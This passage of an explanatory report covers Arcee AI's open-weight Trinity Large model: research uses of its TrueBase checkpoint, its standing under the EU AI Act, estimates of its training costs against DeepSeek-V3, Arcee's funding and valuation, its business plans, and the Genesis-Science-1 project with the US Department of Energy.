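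With Olmo 3, a researcher can search the training text for a benchmark question to see whether a high score might come from memory. She can also trace an odd answer back to documents that may have caused it, or remove a group of documents and train again. None of this is possible with Trinity Large. But the largest Olmo 3 model is dense and has 32 billion parameters, about a twelfth of Trinity's total, so researchers can't use it to study how hundreds of experts behave in a very large network.

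### What researchers can do with TrueBase

TrueBase, the checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens without instruction data, is the most unusual thing Arcee published. Arcee's suggested uses include studying how a sparse model routes tokens and balances its experts.

Arcee saved TrueBase while the learning rate was still at its peak, which matters most to someone who wants to continue the training. Developers who train a finished base model on a large amount of new text usually have to raise the rate again, which can damage some of what the model has learned. A laboratory with a trillion tokens of chemistry papers could instead continue training TrueBase at the same rate and lower it at the end of its own run.

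Researchers could also use TrueBase to test the belief, which Atkins shares, that instruction-like material late in pre-training helps with later reinforcement learning. They could continue training two copies on the same amount of text, with such material in only one, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. This would be expensive, but it would isolate the effect of that material, which comparing TrueBase with Base cannot do.

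TrueBase was very probably trained on a lot of model-written text that resembles an assistant's replies, though the share of rewritten text in the first 10 trillion tokens is unpublished. "No instruction data" means that Arcee had added no datasets made for instruction tuning. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* therefore goes too far in calling the checkpoint an "unspoiled look at foundational intelligence". The model-written text matters to anyone using TrueBase to study what a model learns from ordinary human writing.

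### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets an easier test for openness than the OSI does. It exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the parameters and information about the architecture and use are public. It doesn't require public training data or training code. Both of Trinity's licences appear to qualify. Llama 4's licence probably doesn't, because the European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users.

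An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Arcee's model cards for TrueBase, Preview and Thinking contain no such summary and name only DatologyAI as the data partner.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of that, so the extra duties to assess and reduce such risks do not apply unless the Commission designates it a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

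## What it cost and who paid

Arcee AI says in its release post that it spent $20 million on four models over six months, covering computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. VentureBeat and The Decoder give roughly the same sum, but as the cost of training Trinity Large alone. Arcee's version is more reliable because the company knows what it paid. Dina (2026) also reports in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* that the $20 million covered Arcee's entire 2025 line-up.

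Arcee doesn't name the four models. They are presumably AFM-4.5B, Nano, Mini and Large, although AFM-4.5B came out in July 2025, so Arcee must have spent most of the money for it before the six months began.

Arcee announced the total in January, so it cannot include the later work on Trinity-Large-Thinking. If the 1,152 H100 chips used for that work ran throughout its two months, they added about 1.7 million chip-hours. Pre-training took roughly as many, but on faster chips. The finished reasoning model therefore cost more than the January total, but Arcee has not said how much more.

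### Where the money probably went

Arcee has not published a cost breakdown, but chip-hours (chips × days × 24) give a rough idea of one. The table compares the main run with the other large runs, using the durations Atkins gave Interconnects, on the assumption that the ten bad days came before the 33 days of successful training.

| Run | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 512 H200 | about 30 | 0.37 million |
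| Mini | 512 H200 | about 45 | 0.55 million |
| Large, failed starts | 2,048 B300 | about 10 | 0.49 million |
| Large, main run | 2,048 B300 | 33 | 1.62 million |

If Arcee rented the B300s for $5 an hour each and the H200s for $2.50, the GPU time in these four rows would have cost about $12.9 million. If its 30 employees cost an average of $300,000 a year each, six months of pay adds $4.5 million. That leaves $2.6 million of the $20 million total for data, storage, post-training and everything else. The prices and salaries are guesses, but they show that the total is believable.

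Arcee may not have paid DatologyAI very much for its data, although DatologyAI used a great deal of computing to rewrite the text. Neither company has disclosed the price. Atkins told Interconnects that a good result for the model was good for DatologyAI too, so DatologyAI had a reason to keep its price low.

### DeepSeek's $6 million

*Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) contrasts Arcee's spending with the common belief that a new model costs billions, and mentions reports that DeepSeek trained one for under $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes salaries and earlier research and experiments.

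| | Arcee | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cost | $20 million | $5.6 million |
| Models covered | Four | One |
| Salaries and data | Included | Not included |
| Earlier experiments | Probably included | Not included |
| Pre-training chip-hours | 1.62 million (B300) | 2.66 million (H800) |
| Pre-training computation | 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

The two totals are therefore not comparable. By DeepSeek's method, at the assumed $5 an hour, Trinity Large's main run cost about $8.1 million. That is more than DeepSeek's figure, although Trinity Large's run used about 40% as much computation.

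DeepSeek got about 50% more computation out of each chip-hour than Arcee did, on an older and slower chip, partly because it trained with 8-bit arithmetic. That doesn't support McQuade's claim to Garfinkle that Arcee could comfortably call itself "the most efficient lab in the world". Arcee can more reasonably claim to have done a lot with few people and little money.

Arcee also paid for speed. Atkins told VentureBeat that the previous generation of Nvidia chips could have trained the model, but that it would probably have taken two to three months, by which time rivals would have released newer models. The date the B300 cluster became available set the timetable for Nano and Mini as well.

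### The size of the bet

Reports differ on how much of its money Arcee risked because they use different totals. McQuade told Garfinkle that the company had $30 million in the bank and decided to spend 65 to 70% of it, which is $19.5 million to $21 million. The Decoder compares the $20 million with all the venture capital Arcee had raised and calls it about half. VentureBeat puts that capital at just under $50 million, so the share was closer to 40%. McQuade's percentage is the better measure of the risk, since Arcee had already spent the rest of the capital.

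The money came from three known funding rounds. Arcee AI (2024) lists $5.5 million in January 2024 and $24 million that July, the second led by the venture firm Emergence Capital. *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12* (McQuade, 2025) reports a third in July 2025. Prosperity7 is a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, and M12 belongs to Microsoft. If there were no other rounds, the third raised about $20 million. The announcement described Arcee as a maker of compact models for businesses, although Atkins says the company decided that same month to build a very large one.

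The $20 million also excludes the income Arcee gave up. Atkins said the thirteen people who worked on the model every day would otherwise have trained models for perhaps ten customers at once. McQuade told Interconnects that the customer work had earned money for two years, but not in a "repeatable or sustainable way".

By January, Arcee had perhaps $10 million left and little revenue. Its executives said in the interview that they now had to raise more money.

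### Could another small team do it?

Arcee showed that a company of about 30 people can train a 400-billion-parameter model from scratch. Lambert told Atkins that a serious effort needs about thirteen people. He added that Ant Group's researchers also took about six months to go from basic modelling to a trillion parameters, though Ant is a far larger company.

The thirteen relied heavily on other teams' research. Atkins said they spent about two months settling on an architecture. They looked for methods that another laboratory had already used, or that came from a reputable team with convincing experiments. Many of these methods, including the selection bias, the attention gate and the use of Muon at this scale, came from Chinese companies. Those companies paid for the research, and Arcee's $20 million doesn't include that expense. The papers are public, so the next small team can use them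 too, along with Arcee's own report.

The partners matter more to the claim about team size. If the staff of Prime Intellect and DatologyAI are counted, well over thirteen people made the model. Lambert pointed out that a team without a data partner could download an open dataset instead, but he expected the result to be somewhat worse.

Arcee's success is also weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. If the six changes that followed the early collapses had failed too, the company could hardly have afforded another attempt. "We don't have infinite retries", it wrote in the release post. A small company whose only big run fails is unlikely to publish a technical report about it, so published reports probably make such projects look safer than they are.

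Arcee also didn't get a leading assistant for its money. Atkins said post-training was the main challenge for the following six months, because Arcee was still behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai in that area. In September, McQuade told Garfinkle that the company was trying to catch up with Z.ai's GLM Flash, which was still well ahead of Trinity.

### Earning money from a free model

Arcee cannot charge for the weights. It had tried something similar with MergeKit and with AFM-4.5B, which companies had to pay for once their annual revenue reached about $1.7 million. Atkins concluded that few companies would pay thousands of dollars for software that one of their own researchers could recreate in a week. He now regards open releases as marketing and said that no one would care about Arcee without them.

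The company's main plan is to sell customised models. For most jobs, such as a search agent that makes 30 calls before it answers, Atkins expected to start from the finished model and train it further. A rare programming language might need work at an earlier stage, because the pre-training data included little of it. Arcee has an advantage there over a firm that adapts someone else's model, since it knows what text Trinity was trained on and when.

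Arcee can also use Large to train smaller models, a method called distillation. Atkins gave the example of a company that wants to process invoices. Large may do this very well, but the company doesn't want to run a 400-billion-parameter model on its own machines. Arcee can have Large produce examples of the task and train Mini or Nano on them, which gives the company a model that is good at that one job and cheap to run. Atkins expected the small models to bring the best return in the long term.

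Hosting, the third source of income, looks weak on its own. Anyone may host the same weights without paying Arcee, so competition keeps the price low. At the blended price of $0.17 per million tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for Thinking, Arcee would have to sell about 118 trillion tokens to take in $20 million. Selling that many would take almost six years at the rate people used Preview when it was free, and Arcee would still have to pay for the chips. In January, Atkins was undecided whether to invest heavily in hosting or leave it to others.

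Customisation can turn a software company into a consultancy. Arcee's earlier customers ran their models on different clouds and hardware, and some used ordinary processors. Each arrangement took skilled people's time. Atkins said Arcee had tried to move away from this work, and he wanted to make customising a model faster and easier.

### Refusals, then a billion-dollar valuation

McQuade told the Wall Street Journal that almost every leading venture firm had turned Arcee down, according to 凤凰网科技's account of the August 2026 article. Many investors questioned whether a company that gives its models away could earn real revenue. Others already owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic and didn't want to fund a cheaper alternative. Joe Floyd of Emergence Capital, who helped Arcee raise money, said he heard this second reason repeatedly.

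Floyd has an interest in Arcee, and open models alone cannot explain the refusals. Reflection AI, another American company planning open-weight models, had raised more than $2 billion before releasing its first one. Its investors included Nvidia, which had also backed Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, both of which released open models. Arcee had no such backer and at that point had raised $50 million in total, at a valuation of $240 million.

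Six weeks later, on 16 September 2026, Garfinkle reported that Arcee had raised a new round at a valuation of $1 billion before the new money. Arcee did not disclose the amount, but a source told Garfinkle that it was at least $150 million. A $150 million round would value the company at $1.15 billion afterward and give the new investors about 13% of it. That amount is more than seven times what Arcee says it spent on all four models.

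Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence led the round, and M12, Hitachi and Wipro, which had all invested in 2025, also took part. Vista is a private-equity firm that owns many business-software companies, and Arcee will work extensively with them, according to Garfinkle. They could become customers and provide the steady demand that Arcee lacked in January. But the valuation reflects what investors expect, and Arcee has published no revenue figures.

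### Genesis-Science-1

Arcee will put part of the new money into a much larger model for science, a project it announced with the US Department of Energy on 22 July 2026, before the funding round. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes an open-weight model in the trillion-parameter class, based on the next generation of Trinity. It comes with a controlled system for running long scientific tasks. A researcher might give the model an old Fortran program, a half-finished simulation and conflicting logs. The model would have to repair the code, decide which results to trust and leave a record that another scientist can check. People would still approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of computing resources.

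The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) confirmed on 7 August that the model would be the first in its programme of open models for research. Arcee wants to sell to institutions that need to keep a model on their own machines for years, so a national laboratory is close to its ideal user.

It is less clear whether the department is paying Arcee. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee obtains the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model, while the department and its laboratories contribute scientific material, set the tasks and judge the results. The public descriptions of the project mention no payment to Arcee, so the project may cost the company money, at least at first.

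A trillion-parameter model that activates the same share of its parameters as Trinity Large and trains on as much text would need about two and a half times as much computation. Pre-training it on the same cluster at the same speed would take about 83 days.

Arcee promised to release the model by the end of 2026. On the programme's website, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) gave outside contributors until 28 August to deliver the first pre-training material. An 83-day run that began then would have ended in the second half of November, leaving about six weeks for post-training and testing. Arcee does not seem to have released the model by early December.
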